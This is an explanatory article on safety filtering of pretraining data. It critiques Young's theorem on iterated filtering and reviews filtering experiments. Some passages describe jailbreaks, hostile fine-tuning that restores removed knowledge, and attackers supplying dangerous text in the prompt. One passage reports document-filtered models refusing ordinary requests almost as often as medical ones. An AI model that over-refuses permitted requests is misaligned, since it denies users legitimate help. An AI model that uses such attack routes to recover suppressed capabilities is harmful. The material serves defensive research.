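# Repeated Safety Filtering of Pretraining Data and Its Cost in Capability

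## Filtering training data once and repeatedly

Pretraining data filtering is a safety method in which developers remove harmful documents from a language model's training text before the model learns from it. The aim is a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, whereas other methods teach a model to withhold dangerous knowledge it already has. Developers ordinarily filter the text once. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Robin Young proposes a repeated version in which a model trained on the filtered text filters that text again, a new model learns from what is left, and the cycle continues. Each pass can remove harmful text that the previous one missed, but it can also remove text that the model needed for legitimate work.

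Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and often needs the most computation and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It adjusts the model's internal parameters to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A pretrained model encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions. The second stage, post-training, uses worked examples and human feedback to turn it into an assistant. Developers usually teach the model to refuse dangerous requests during this stage.

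### Classifiers and their errors

People can't read 15 trillion tokens, so developers use software to filter them. A harmfulness classifier is a program that scores, say from 0 to 1, how likely a document is to belong to the class the developer wants to remove. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter discards every document that scores at or above it. Some filters use crude methods, such as Meta's count of "dirty words" to find adult websites. Others use a language model to check each document against written instructions.

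A filter can let a harmful document through, or it can throw a harmless one away. Two measures keep track of these errors. Precision is the share of discarded documents that really are harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful documents that the filter discards. Suppose a corpus holds one million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a developer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Documents discarded | Harmful among them | Harmless among them | Precision | Recall |
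|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 9,500 | 50,500 | 16% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold removes 1,500 more harmful documents and 38,500 more harmless ones. Even at 0.8, where the filter wrongly removes only 1.2% of the harmless documents, it removes more harmless documents than harmful ones because 99% of the original documents were harmless. In the notation for repeated filtering, p is the removal rate, which is the recall of one round, and q is the false-positive rate, which is the share of useful, harmless documents that the round discards by mistake.

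The same choice arises with real filters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a keyword filter designed to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI from the corpus. The filter favoured recall over precision and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The paper considers it too blunt for production models. Better classifiers help, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several remaining difficulties: the cost of filtering, the many languages of the web, cultural bias in deciding what is offensive, and the fact that a text's harmfulness often depends on its context.

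Dual-use text raises a separate problem, because a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals may help both a vaccine researcher and a weapon builder. Such documents are harmful but also support abilities the developer wants. Better accuracy can't solve this problem, since a filter that found every harmful document would discard all the dual-use ones too. Young's bound on the capability lost for a given gain in safety starts from this overlap between harmful and useful documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)* adds that, with dual-use information, a developer mostly cares about what the end user can get out of the model, which filtering the corpus controls only indirectly. The paper still favours filtering as the safer option while post-training safeguards are weak, partly because a developer could later train the dual-use material back in at reasonable cost.

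### Why filter before training

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, describes three points at which a developer can control a model: the pretraining data, post-training, and the moment of use. Controls at the last two points leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to suppress it. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that the many known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) show how fragile suppression is, and that it is plausible only while users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

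That condition fails for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and partner institutions, reports that post-training methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, while its filtered models resisted such attacks for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. It also warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a search tool or a user supplies, so filtering should be one safeguard among several.

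The *Singapore Consensus* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error prone and slow to produce feedback. A developer who finds after training that the filtering threshold was wrong may have to pretrain again to correct it.

### Young's loop

The preprint number of Young's paper indicates January 2025, but the second version dates from late January 2026 at the earliest. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, and a paper by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), now titled *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, that first appeared in January 2026.

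The procedure starts from the original corpus, D, and runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the current corpus. In the first round this is D.
2. Use that model to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness against a constitution, meaning a written statement of principles about what is acceptable.
3. Keep the documents that score below the threshold. They form the next corpus.
4. Train a new model on that corpus and go back to step 2.

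In symbols, if Cₜ is the corpus at round t, sₜ(d) the score that the model trained on Cₜ gives to document d, and τ the threshold, then

Cₜ₊₁ = {d in Cₜ : sₜ(d) < τ}, with C₀ = D.

Each round scores only the documents that the previous round kept, so a discarded document is never reconsidered. Every round uses the same constitution, but a different model applies it. In practice, step 2 would also require some unstated post-training before the model could apply the constitution, because a model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

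A model trained on the raw corpus is expected to remove the obviously harmful documents. Young argues that its successor, trained on the filtered text, can catch subtler ones that the first model missed. But the successor may instead be worse at recognizing harm, because it has seen less of it. Young's argument depends only partly on the filter improving, since the amount of harmful text keeps shrinking even if each round removes the same share of what is left. Young also argues that the process settles at a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it would remove nothing more.

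All of this is theory. Young reports no experiments and calls on researchers with the means to pretrain models to run them.

Part of the motivation is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Young argues that people cannot easily inspect a model's parameters but can read its corpus, and that even one round of filtering yields a judgement on every document, which interpretability researchers might use. This helps, but only to a limited extent, because the harmful documents that remain are hard to find by sampling. In the example above, the first pass at the 0.8 threshold leaves 2,000 harmful documents among 980,000, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would expect to find about two. The list of discarded documents is shorter and easier to check, but checking it can only find documents the filter removed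 wrongly, not those it missed.

The computation required is the more immediate obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a multi-stage filter that needed less than 1% of the computation later spent on training the model, but Young's loop adds a training run to every round. By the usual estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3 model. Processing a token without training on it takes about two operations per parameter. If a model of that size scored its own corpus, this would add roughly a third, for a total near 5 × 10²⁵ operations per round. A developer could avoid most of this computation by running the early rounds with small models, or by using a model it had already trained for another purpose.

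### What developers do now

Filtering data before training is established practice, at least when done once. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists it as one of five current safeguards, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had already listed it among ways to limit a model's capabilities.

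Developers confirm the practice in their documents but give little detail. OpenAI reports using safety classifiers for GPT-5.6 to prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. It mentions "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training" in its European summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic names deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. EleutherAI has observed that developers who report filtering do not describe their methods or say how much they remove, which makes it hard to tell how far any of them filters beyond the obvious categories.

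Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a large open-weight model, the kind for which the argument for filtering is strongest. The company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content and redacted personal data. It explicitly leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs.

The closest published precedent for Young's loop at a major developer is Meta's use of Llama 2 to prepare data for Llama 3. In its release announcement, Meta (2024) wrote that earlier Llama models were "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data". Meta's researchers described their quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model and had it decide whether sample web documents met them. They then trained much smaller classifiers on those decisions and used one to score the documents for quality.

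An earlier model therefore helped choose a later model's corpus, but it selected for quality, and Meta used separate filters to remove harmful and adult websites. The corpus also grew between generations, from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. This supports the idea that a model can usefully label training data for its successor, but it provides no evidence on whether a second or third round of safety filtering would find anything the first had missed.

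*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) also tested repeated filtering for quality, training a model on pairs of images and captions over eight rounds. At each filtering step, the model scored the next 12.8 million pairs, and the following training mix sampled the top-scoring 30% twice as often. A model trained from scratch on the final mix performed about as well as one trained on data selected with help from OpenAI's CLIP, a strong existing model. This is encouraging for the idea of a model selecting its own data, but the procedure gave more weight to good examples, whereas Young's would delete bad ones.

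### Filtering and generated text

Iterated filtering differs from training a model on text that it wrote itself. In Young's loop, the model's output is used only to decide which documents to keep, so every document in the final corpus was already in the original one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) instead describes a model that generates synthetic text to improve its own pretraining. Repeated training on generated text can end in collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety as errors carry over from each model to the next. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes a remedy for collapse in fine-tuning. Filtering adds no new text, so it cannot pass on errors in this way, but it can still narrow a corpus, for instance if the classifier keeps discarding harmless text in one dialect.

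Tan and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches. They divide training documents into short chunks and use a strong existing model to rewrite unsafe continuations into safe ones. The same kind of model then judges the original chunk, the rewrite and the new model's own continuations, and the new model learns from these judgments. The method improved safety by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining. They also argue for keeping some unsafe text in training, because a model trained without it does not learn to steer towards a safe reply when a user supplies such text. This objection applies even to a single round of filtering, and it would become stronger with each further round that removed more unsafe text.

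## The bound on capability lost for safety gained

Young states as a theorem that the share of useful documents a filter removes is at most the safety gain multiplied by a measure of how much harmful and useful text overlap. The theorem is false as stated, but a corrected version follows from the same definitions. The corrected version is less reassuring about strict filtering, mainly because it counts the harmless documents that a filter discards by mistake.

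### The theorem

Everything in the theorem is a count of documents. The original corpus D contains a set H of harmful documents and a set U of useful ones, and the dual-use documents, B, are those that belong to both. Vertical bars give the size of a set, so |H| is the number of harmful documents. For a filtered corpus C, Young defines the safety gain S and the capability retention K as

S = (number of harmful documents missing from C) / |H|

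K = (number of useful documents still in C) / |U|

An S of 1 means that no harmful document remains, and a K of 1 means that every useful document does. The share of useful documents lost is 1 − K. Theorem 4 in Young's paper then reads: for any corpus C contained in D,

K ≥ 1 − S · |B|/|U|.

Young calls |B|/|U| the entanglement ratio. It is the share of useful documents that are also harmful.

A corpus of 10,000 documents makes the formula concrete. Suppose it divides as follows:

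| Kind of document | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful only | 800 |
| Dual-use | 200 |
| Useful only | 7,800 |
| Neither harmful nor useful | 1,200 |

Here |H| = 1,000, |U| = 8,000 and |B| = 200, so the entanglement ratio is 2.5%. For a filter that removes 90% of the harmful documents, the theorem gives K ≥ 1 − 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.9775. The developer would lose at most 2.25% of the useful documents, or 180. Even if the filter removed every harmful document, the developer would lose at most 2.5% of the useful ones.

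If this bound were right, a developer could estimate the overlap from a sample of the corpus, choose a safety gain, and calculate the largest possible capability loss before training anything. The bound would also hold for every filter, however accurate, because the formula has no term for filter accuracy.

### The proof, line by line

The first of the three steps in Young's proof states that a safety gain of S requires removing at least S·|H| harmful documents. This is correct, and by the definition of S the number is exactly S·|H|, or 900 in the example, where S = 0.9. But a filter also removes harmless documents, which Young never counts in the proof.

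In Young's worst case, the removed documents are "maximally useful (all from B)". Every harmful document that the filter removes is then also a useful one, so the loss is S·|H|/|U| until the filter has removed all the dual-use documents. After that, the loss stays at |B|/|U|.

In the last step, Young multiplies S·|H|/|U| by |B|/|H| to get S·|B|/|U|. The factor |B|/|H| is the share of harmful documents that are dual-use, which is 20% in the example. Multiplying by it gives the average for a filter that picks harmful documents without regard to their usefulness, because about one in five of its picks would be dual-use. But in the worst case that Young has just described, every pick is dual-use, so the factor should be 1.

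Even a filter that picks documents at random meets the bound only on average. If it picked 900 of the 1,000 harmful documents, it would remove 180 dual-use documents on average, and between 173 and 187 about 19 times in 20. A little under half the time it would remove more than 180 and so break the bound. These violations would be tiny, and negligible as a share of the total in a corpus of realistic size. The serious failures come from filters that do not pick at random.

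### Filters that break the bound

Suppose a filter removes only the 200 dual-use documents. It removes 200 of 1,000 harmful documents, so S = 0.2, and keeps 7,800 of 8,000 useful ones, so K = 0.975. The theorem gives K ≥ 1 − 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.995. The true loss is 2.5%, five times the theorem's maximum of 0.5%.

Such a filter is plausible. The 800 purely harmful documents might be abuse and descriptions of gore, and the 200 dual-use documents might be virology papers. A filter built from technical vocabulary would catch the papers and miss most of the abuse. The stronger of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* is built this way. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology, and the filter removed any training document that contained at least two of them. That filter targeted only biology, where a word list makes sense. Under a constitution that also covered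 abuse, the same list would remove dual-use text far faster than harmful text in general.

In this kind of case, the loss exceeds the formula's limit by a factor of |H|/|B|, which is 5 in the example. This factor grows as dual-use text becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 harmful documents were dual-use, a filter that removed just those 10 would lose a hundred times the formula's limit. The loss would still be small, at 10 useful documents out of 8,000.

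The bound fails in a different way when a filter has false positives. Suppose a filter removes 400 useful, harmless documents and no harmful ones. Then S = 0 and K = 7,600/8,000 = 0.95, but the theorem gives K ≥ 1, or no loss. The most extreme case is a filter that deletes the whole corpus. The theorem covers this case because an empty corpus is still contained in D. Here S = 1 and K = 0, but the formula gives K ≥ 0.975.

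The theorem still fails if everything the filter discards counts as harmful, which rules out false positives. The 400 wrongly discarded documents then become both harmful and dual-use, so |H| rises to 1,400 and |B| to 600. The safety gain is now 400/1,400, or about 0.29, and the entanglement ratio is 7.5%. The formula gives a maximum loss of about 2.1%, but the developer has still lost 5%.

The 2026 version of the paper states the theorem as given above. The author page for *Robin Young* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists four other papers but not this one, so no amended conference version appears there. The corrections below come from working through the paper's definitions and are not in the paper itself.

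### The two missing assumptions

The theorem becomes true if two assumptions hold together:

- The filter removes no useful, harmless documents.
- The filter removes dual-use documents at no higher a rate than harmful documents overall.

The only useful documents the filter removes are dual-use (first assumption), and it removes at most S·|B| of them (second assumption). Dividing this bound by |U| gives Young's formula.

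The assumption of no false positives is unrealistic for filters that developers tune to miss as little as possible. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately set its filters to err towards removing too much, and the stronger one discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding a trained classifier to check the flagged documents cleared nearly half of them and reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a corpus of educational web pages by removing the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens, although their threshold for labelling a test document as medical covered only the top 5%. They accept that a deeper cut removes more of the target but also more of the text worth keeping.

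The assumption about dual-use documents is more plausible, at least for some filters. Young expects early rounds to remove slurs, gore and other material with almost no useful content, and suspects that "only later iterations" would have to weigh dual-use text. A filter that worked in this order would remove dual-use documents more slowly than the rest of the harmful set, as the theorem assumes. But the order depends on the filter and its constitution, so a developer would have to check it. The assumption can easily fail when the filter responds to technical content, as in the virology example.

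### The corrected range

Let b be the number of dual-use documents that the filter removes, and F the number of useful, harmless documents that it removes. Every useful document that disappears is one or the other, so

1 − K = (b + F)/|U|.

This is an exact count, with no assumption behind it. The remaining work is to find out what the safety gain implies about b.

The upper limit is simple. The filter removes S·|H| harmful documents in total, so it can't remove more dual-use documents than that, and it also can't remove more than exist. The lower limit comes from the harmful documents that survive, of which there are (1 − S)·|H|. Even if every survivor is dual-use, the filter must have removed the rest of the dual-use documents, which number |B| − (1 − S)·|H|. When this figure is negative, the survivors have room for all the dual-use documents and the lower limit is zero. Written out, the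 range is

max(0, S|H| − |H| + |B|) ≤ b ≤ min(S|H|, |B|).

Adding F to each end and dividing by |U| gives the smallest and largest possible loss.

At S = 0.9, the filter removes 900 harmful documents and 100 survive. In the best case, all 100 survivors are dual-use, so the filter has removed only the other 100 dual-use documents. With no false positives, the loss is 100/8,000, or 1.25%. In the worst case, none of the survivors is dual-use, so the filter has removed all 200 dual-use documents and the loss is 2.5%. Young's formula gives 2.25%, which lies between the two.

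The same calculation at other safety gains, still with no false positives, gives the following losses:

| Safety gain | Dual-use documents removed | Smallest loss | Loss by Young's formula | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 100 | 0% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 200 | 0% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 200 | 0% | 1.25% | 2.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 to 200 | 0% | 2.00% | 2.50% |
| 0.9 | 100 to 200 | 1.25% | 2.25% | 2.50% |
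| 1.0 | 200 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.50% |

For any safety gain between 0.2 and 0.8, the capability loss could be anything from zero to the full 2.5%. In this range of gains, the loss depends on which harmful documents the filter removed and cannot be predicted from how much harmful text it removed.

The smallest loss stays at zero until S reaches 0.8, because a filter that could tell purely harmful documents from those that are also useful would remove the 800 purely harmful ones first. Young makes the same point informally by saying that much harmful content can go "for free". After that, every further harmful document removed is also a useful one, so the loss rises steeply. Even with the best filter, raising S from 0.9 to 1 increases the loss by 1.25 percentage points, whereas Young's formula gives an increase of 0.25. This matters particularly for iterated filtering, because later rounds are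 supposed to work at high values of S, where Young's linear formula most understates the capability lost for each further gain in safety.

A filter can remove harmful documents without any loss of capability only up to S = 1 − |B|/|H|, which does not depend on the entanglement ratio. Consider a second corpus that also has 8,000 useful documents and 200 dual-use ones, but only 250 harmful documents. Its entanglement ratio is the same 2.5%, so Young's formula gives the same answers for both. At S = 0.8, however, only 50 harmful documents remain, so the filter must have removed at least 150 dual-use ones. The loss is at least 1.88%, while in the original corpus it could have been zero. A developer who wants to know how much safety a filter can add without reducing capability needs the dual-use share of the harmful text, because the entanglement ratio gives only the maximum loss from removing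 dual-use documents.

### Adding the false positives

S does not determine F, because a filter with a given safety gain could discard none of the useful, harmless documents or all of them. No formula based only on S and the overlap can therefore bound the total loss. The developer has to supply a separate figure, such as the false-positive rate q. After one round, F = q(|U| − |B|), which is 7,800q in the example.

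The filter in the earlier million-document example shows how much this can matter. It discarded about 1.2% of the harmless documents at a threshold of 0.8 and about 5.1% at 0.5. Suppose it behaves the same way on the 10,000-document corpus and makes mistakes about useful documents as often as about other harmless ones:

| Threshold | Safety gain | Useful, harmless documents removed | Loss by Young's formula | Possible loss |
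|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 95 | 2.00% | 1.19% to 3.69% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 398 | 2.38% | 6.85% to 7.48% |

By the corrected count, the stricter threshold loses at least 3.16 more points of capability, almost all of it from removing text that was never harmful. Young's formula makes the threshold look much more favorable, with 15 points of extra safety for 0.38 points of capability.

In this corpus, false positives account for more of the capability loss than all the dual-use documents together once q passes 200/7,800, or about 2.6%. This threshold falls as the overlap between harmful and useful text shrinks. A small entanglement ratio therefore means that removing dual-use text sacrifices little capability, but also that ordinary classifier errors will probably cause most of the loss. Because discarded documents never return, F cannot shrink from one round to the next.

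### Where each version is tight

A bound is tight if some possible case reaches it, so nobody can improve it without assuming more. Both ends of the corrected range are tight for every achievable safety gain. A filter that removes dual-use documents before any others reaches the largest loss, and one that leaves them until last reaches the smallest. This holds for any value of F, because the choice among harmful documents does not affect the choice among harmless ones.

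Young's formula is also tight if the two missing assumptions hold. At S = 0.9, a filter that removes 180 dual-use documents, 720 purely harmful ones and nothing else meets both assumptions and loses exactly the 2.25% that the formula gives. Without the assumptions, the loss can be higher or lower than the formula's value.

A developer who can rule out false positives but knows nothing about how the filter treats dual-use text can also use a simpler bound, K ≥ 1 − |B|/|U|. It is weaker than Young's, since it allows the full 2.5% loss at every safety gain, but it is true. It is tight whenever S is at least |B|/|H|, which is 0.2 in the example. Below that, the filter has removed too few harmful documents to cause the full loss, and S·|H|/|U| is the better bound on the loss.

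The corrected range and Young's formula agree in two situations, provided F is zero. The first is a safety gain of 1, which requires removing every dual-use document. The second is a corpus in which all the harmful documents are dual-use, so the order of removal makes no difference because removing each harmful document also removes one useful document. A filter aimed at a single technical subject could come close to this second situation if nearly everything it was meant to remove also had legitimate uses.

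### What survives of the theorem

Young concludes from the theorem that when harmful and useful content are mostly separate, "high safety is achievable with minimal capability loss". This still holds, because "achievable" requires only that some filter could do it, and for every safety gain possible in a given corpus, some choice of documents keeps the loss within Young's formula. The smallest value of b is either zero or |B| − (1 − S)|H|. Since there are at least as many harmful documents as dual-use ones, the second expression is at most |B| − (1 − S)|B|, which equals S·|B|.

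The mistake is generalizing from "some corpus C" to "any corpus C". A developer who could reliably separate purely harmful, dual-use, and harmless text would do at least as well as the formula implies, but an ordinary classifier doesn't guarantee this.

Young leaves open whether "structural assumptions" could give tighter bounds. They can, and one natural choice is an assumption about how the filter treats the two kinds of harmful text. Suppose it removes purely harmful documents at least c times as fast as dual-use ones. If it removes a share r of the dual-use documents, then it removes at least a share c·r of the others, and so

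S|H| ≥ r|B| + c·r(|H| − |B|).

Solving for r and allowing for false positives gives

1 − K ≤ (|B|/|U|) · S|H| / (|B| + c(|H| − |B|)) + F/|U|.

When c = 1 and F = 0, this expression is Young's formula. With c = 2 and a safety gain of 0.45, the filter removes at most 50 dual-use documents, and the loss without false positives is at most 0.63%, compared with 1.13% under Young's formula. With c = 0.5, the filter may remove dual-use documents up to twice as fast as purely harmful ones, and the loss can reach 1.25% for a safety gain of 0.3, compared with 0.75% under Young's formula. A developer could estimate c by running the filter on a few thousand documents that experts had already labeled as dual-use or purely harmful, though c might change from round to round as the filter and the corpus change.

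Young also suggests replacing deletion with reweighting. A model would compare documents in pairs, and those that lost more comparisons would appear less often in training. Young expects this might achieve the same safety with less loss of capability, because dual-use text would remain available at low probability. The counts don't support this. Halving the weight of all 200 dual-use documents removes as much harmful weight, and as much useful weight, as deleting 100 of them. Any advantage of reweighting must come from how models learn from text they rarely see, which K does not measure. K is also only a count of documents, and it may not track what a model can do.

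After filtering, a developer can estimate the loss without any of these bounds by reading a random sample of the discarded documents, since b + F is the number of useful documents among them. In the example at the 0.8 threshold, the filter discards about 909 documents, of which between 95 and 295 are useful. A random sample of 200 should contain about 21 useful documents at the low end of that range and about 65 at the high end, which is enough of a difference to distinguish a filter that discards few useful documents from one that discards many.

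## Measured costs of a single filtering pass

Most experiments with one round of filtering have found only small losses in the abilities that developers want to keep. Researchers did not count dual-use documents in any of the experiments discussed here, so none measures the entanglement ratio directly. Instead, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. They then compared the two on a forget domain, the subject the filter is meant to keep out, and on a retain domain, which the model should still learn. The most informative retain domain is the one closest to the forbidden subject, such as ordinary biology when the filter targets bioweapons. A loss there could come from removing dual-use documents or from removing harmless ones by mistake, and researchers cannot tell which from the comparison.

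### Weapons knowledge

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of classifying a document:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written constitution
- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model fine-tuned on weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
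- the same comparison, but with weapons documents placed in the specialised model's prompt
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of adjacent words
- a list of names that warrant caution, which scores a document by how densely they occur

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers used the small model to scan the pretraining corpus because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all of it would have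 been too expensive.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch at a range of thresholds, one on unfiltered text and one on an equal number of filtered examples. At their preferred threshold, 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic reports.

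The safety gain is modest, because two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained and the unfiltered model had little to begin with. If the margin of ±0.4 points on each score is a standard error, the true relative reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

At the same threshold, the filtered model showed no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. A real loss of about one point could still have gone undetected if the other multiple-choice tests had the same margins of error as the weapons questions. Across filters and thresholds, overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology, where some overlap with weapons text would be expected. Mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

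The researchers also tested two additions to the small classifier. Also using the list of names to flag documents did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the results worse. The model trained on that corpus scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered model, even though the prompted classifier had performed best in the synthetic tests.

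Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents, and that harm may be easier to learn from labelled examples than to specify in a prompt. Either explanation would be a problem for Young's loop, which also relies on a written constitution. The result also means that a developer cannot assume the removal rate p or the false-positive rate q measured on a synthetic test will hold for the corpus.

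### A larger test in biology

*Deep Ignorance* shows more clearly what filtering can remove, because its models were large enough to learn more of the subject. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and by the end the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

Their full filter adds a second stage to the word list described earlier, in which a classifier decides which flagged documents to discard. The researchers made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small text-analysis model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Because it processes only the documents the word list flags, it used about 0.83% of the computation that went into training the language model. Only the weaker of their two filters uses the classifier, and only in the last phase of training.

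A score of 50% on WMDP overstates what a model knows. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they built two harder versions. One keeps 868 questions, dropping any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model but still retained some knowledge. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model rate each answer separately, so that it can't compare them. The filtered models fell to about chance on this version. This weakness in WMDP may also affect Anthropic's figures, since part of the 5.8-point lead that survived filtering could be skill at guessing.

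To measure the cost in capability, the researchers used 53 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, along with tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday inference. They found no apparent net loss outside biology, even though the stronger filter probably discarded a good deal of harmless science because it had no classifier to clear wrongly flagged documents.

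Two features of the experiment could make the loss in capability look smaller than it was. For the weaker filter, the researchers replaced discarded documents with scientific ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. They also acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect. Filtering out 8% of the documents did not lower the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores on these tests, but those documents may still have been useful.

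### How long the protection lasts

The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported computing time that an attack of that length costs only about $50, and certainly less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be the harder part.

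*Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore their knowledge of the biology excluded from their pretraining data. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the protection of models that used circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts could answer these from memory, but others needed the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented them from doing so, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

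This failure matters less if the attacker must find the dangerous passage first, since someone who has the passage can read it without a model. It can even make up for some of the capability lost to filtering. A company that hosts its own model could connect it to a library of dual-use papers for trusted users only, which would restore much of that capability for a vaccine researcher.

### Medicine and its neighbour, biology

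Small models contain too little knowledge about weapons for an experiment to show much. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford therefore used medicine as a stand-in for the domain to forget, with biology as the closest domain to retain. They counted clinical information, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not public health, psychology, or biochemistry and genetics without a medical use. The overlap they measured depends on this classification. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

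The study compared filtering by document with filtering by token. A document filter discards a whole page if it is mostly about medicine. A token filter picks out the medical words and phrases on a page and handles them in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but it replaces the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

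Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They divide the computation used to train a filtered model by their estimate of the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 19%, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by about 56%. The slowdown measures what a model can predict, and it cannot be converted into S or K.

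Other tests confirmed the difference. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were often fluent but wrong. One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions, but the researchers found no drop in the other sciences or in subjects outside science. Document filtering did about as well as token filtering on all the retained subjects.

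The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. As models got larger, medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. This trend is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than any leading system. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

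Document filtering also had a cost that knowledge tests would not measure. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. A developer who filters whole documents may therefore find it harder to add the usual safeguards afterwards.

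### Why a smaller unit reduces the overlap

An article about hospital funding might contain 500 words of medical detail and 500 words of economics. A document filter treats the whole article as both harmful and useful, so it belongs to B and the developer must keep or lose all of it. A token filter can remove the medical half and keep the rest. If each half serves only one purpose, the article no longer adds to the overlap.

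Splitting documents into smaller pieces can reduce the amount of dual-use text but cannot increase it, as long as the harm and the usefulness each lie in particular passages. Any piece that is both harmful and useful must come from a document that was already both. The entanglement ratio usually falls too, but not always, because splitting also removes padding from the text counted as useful.

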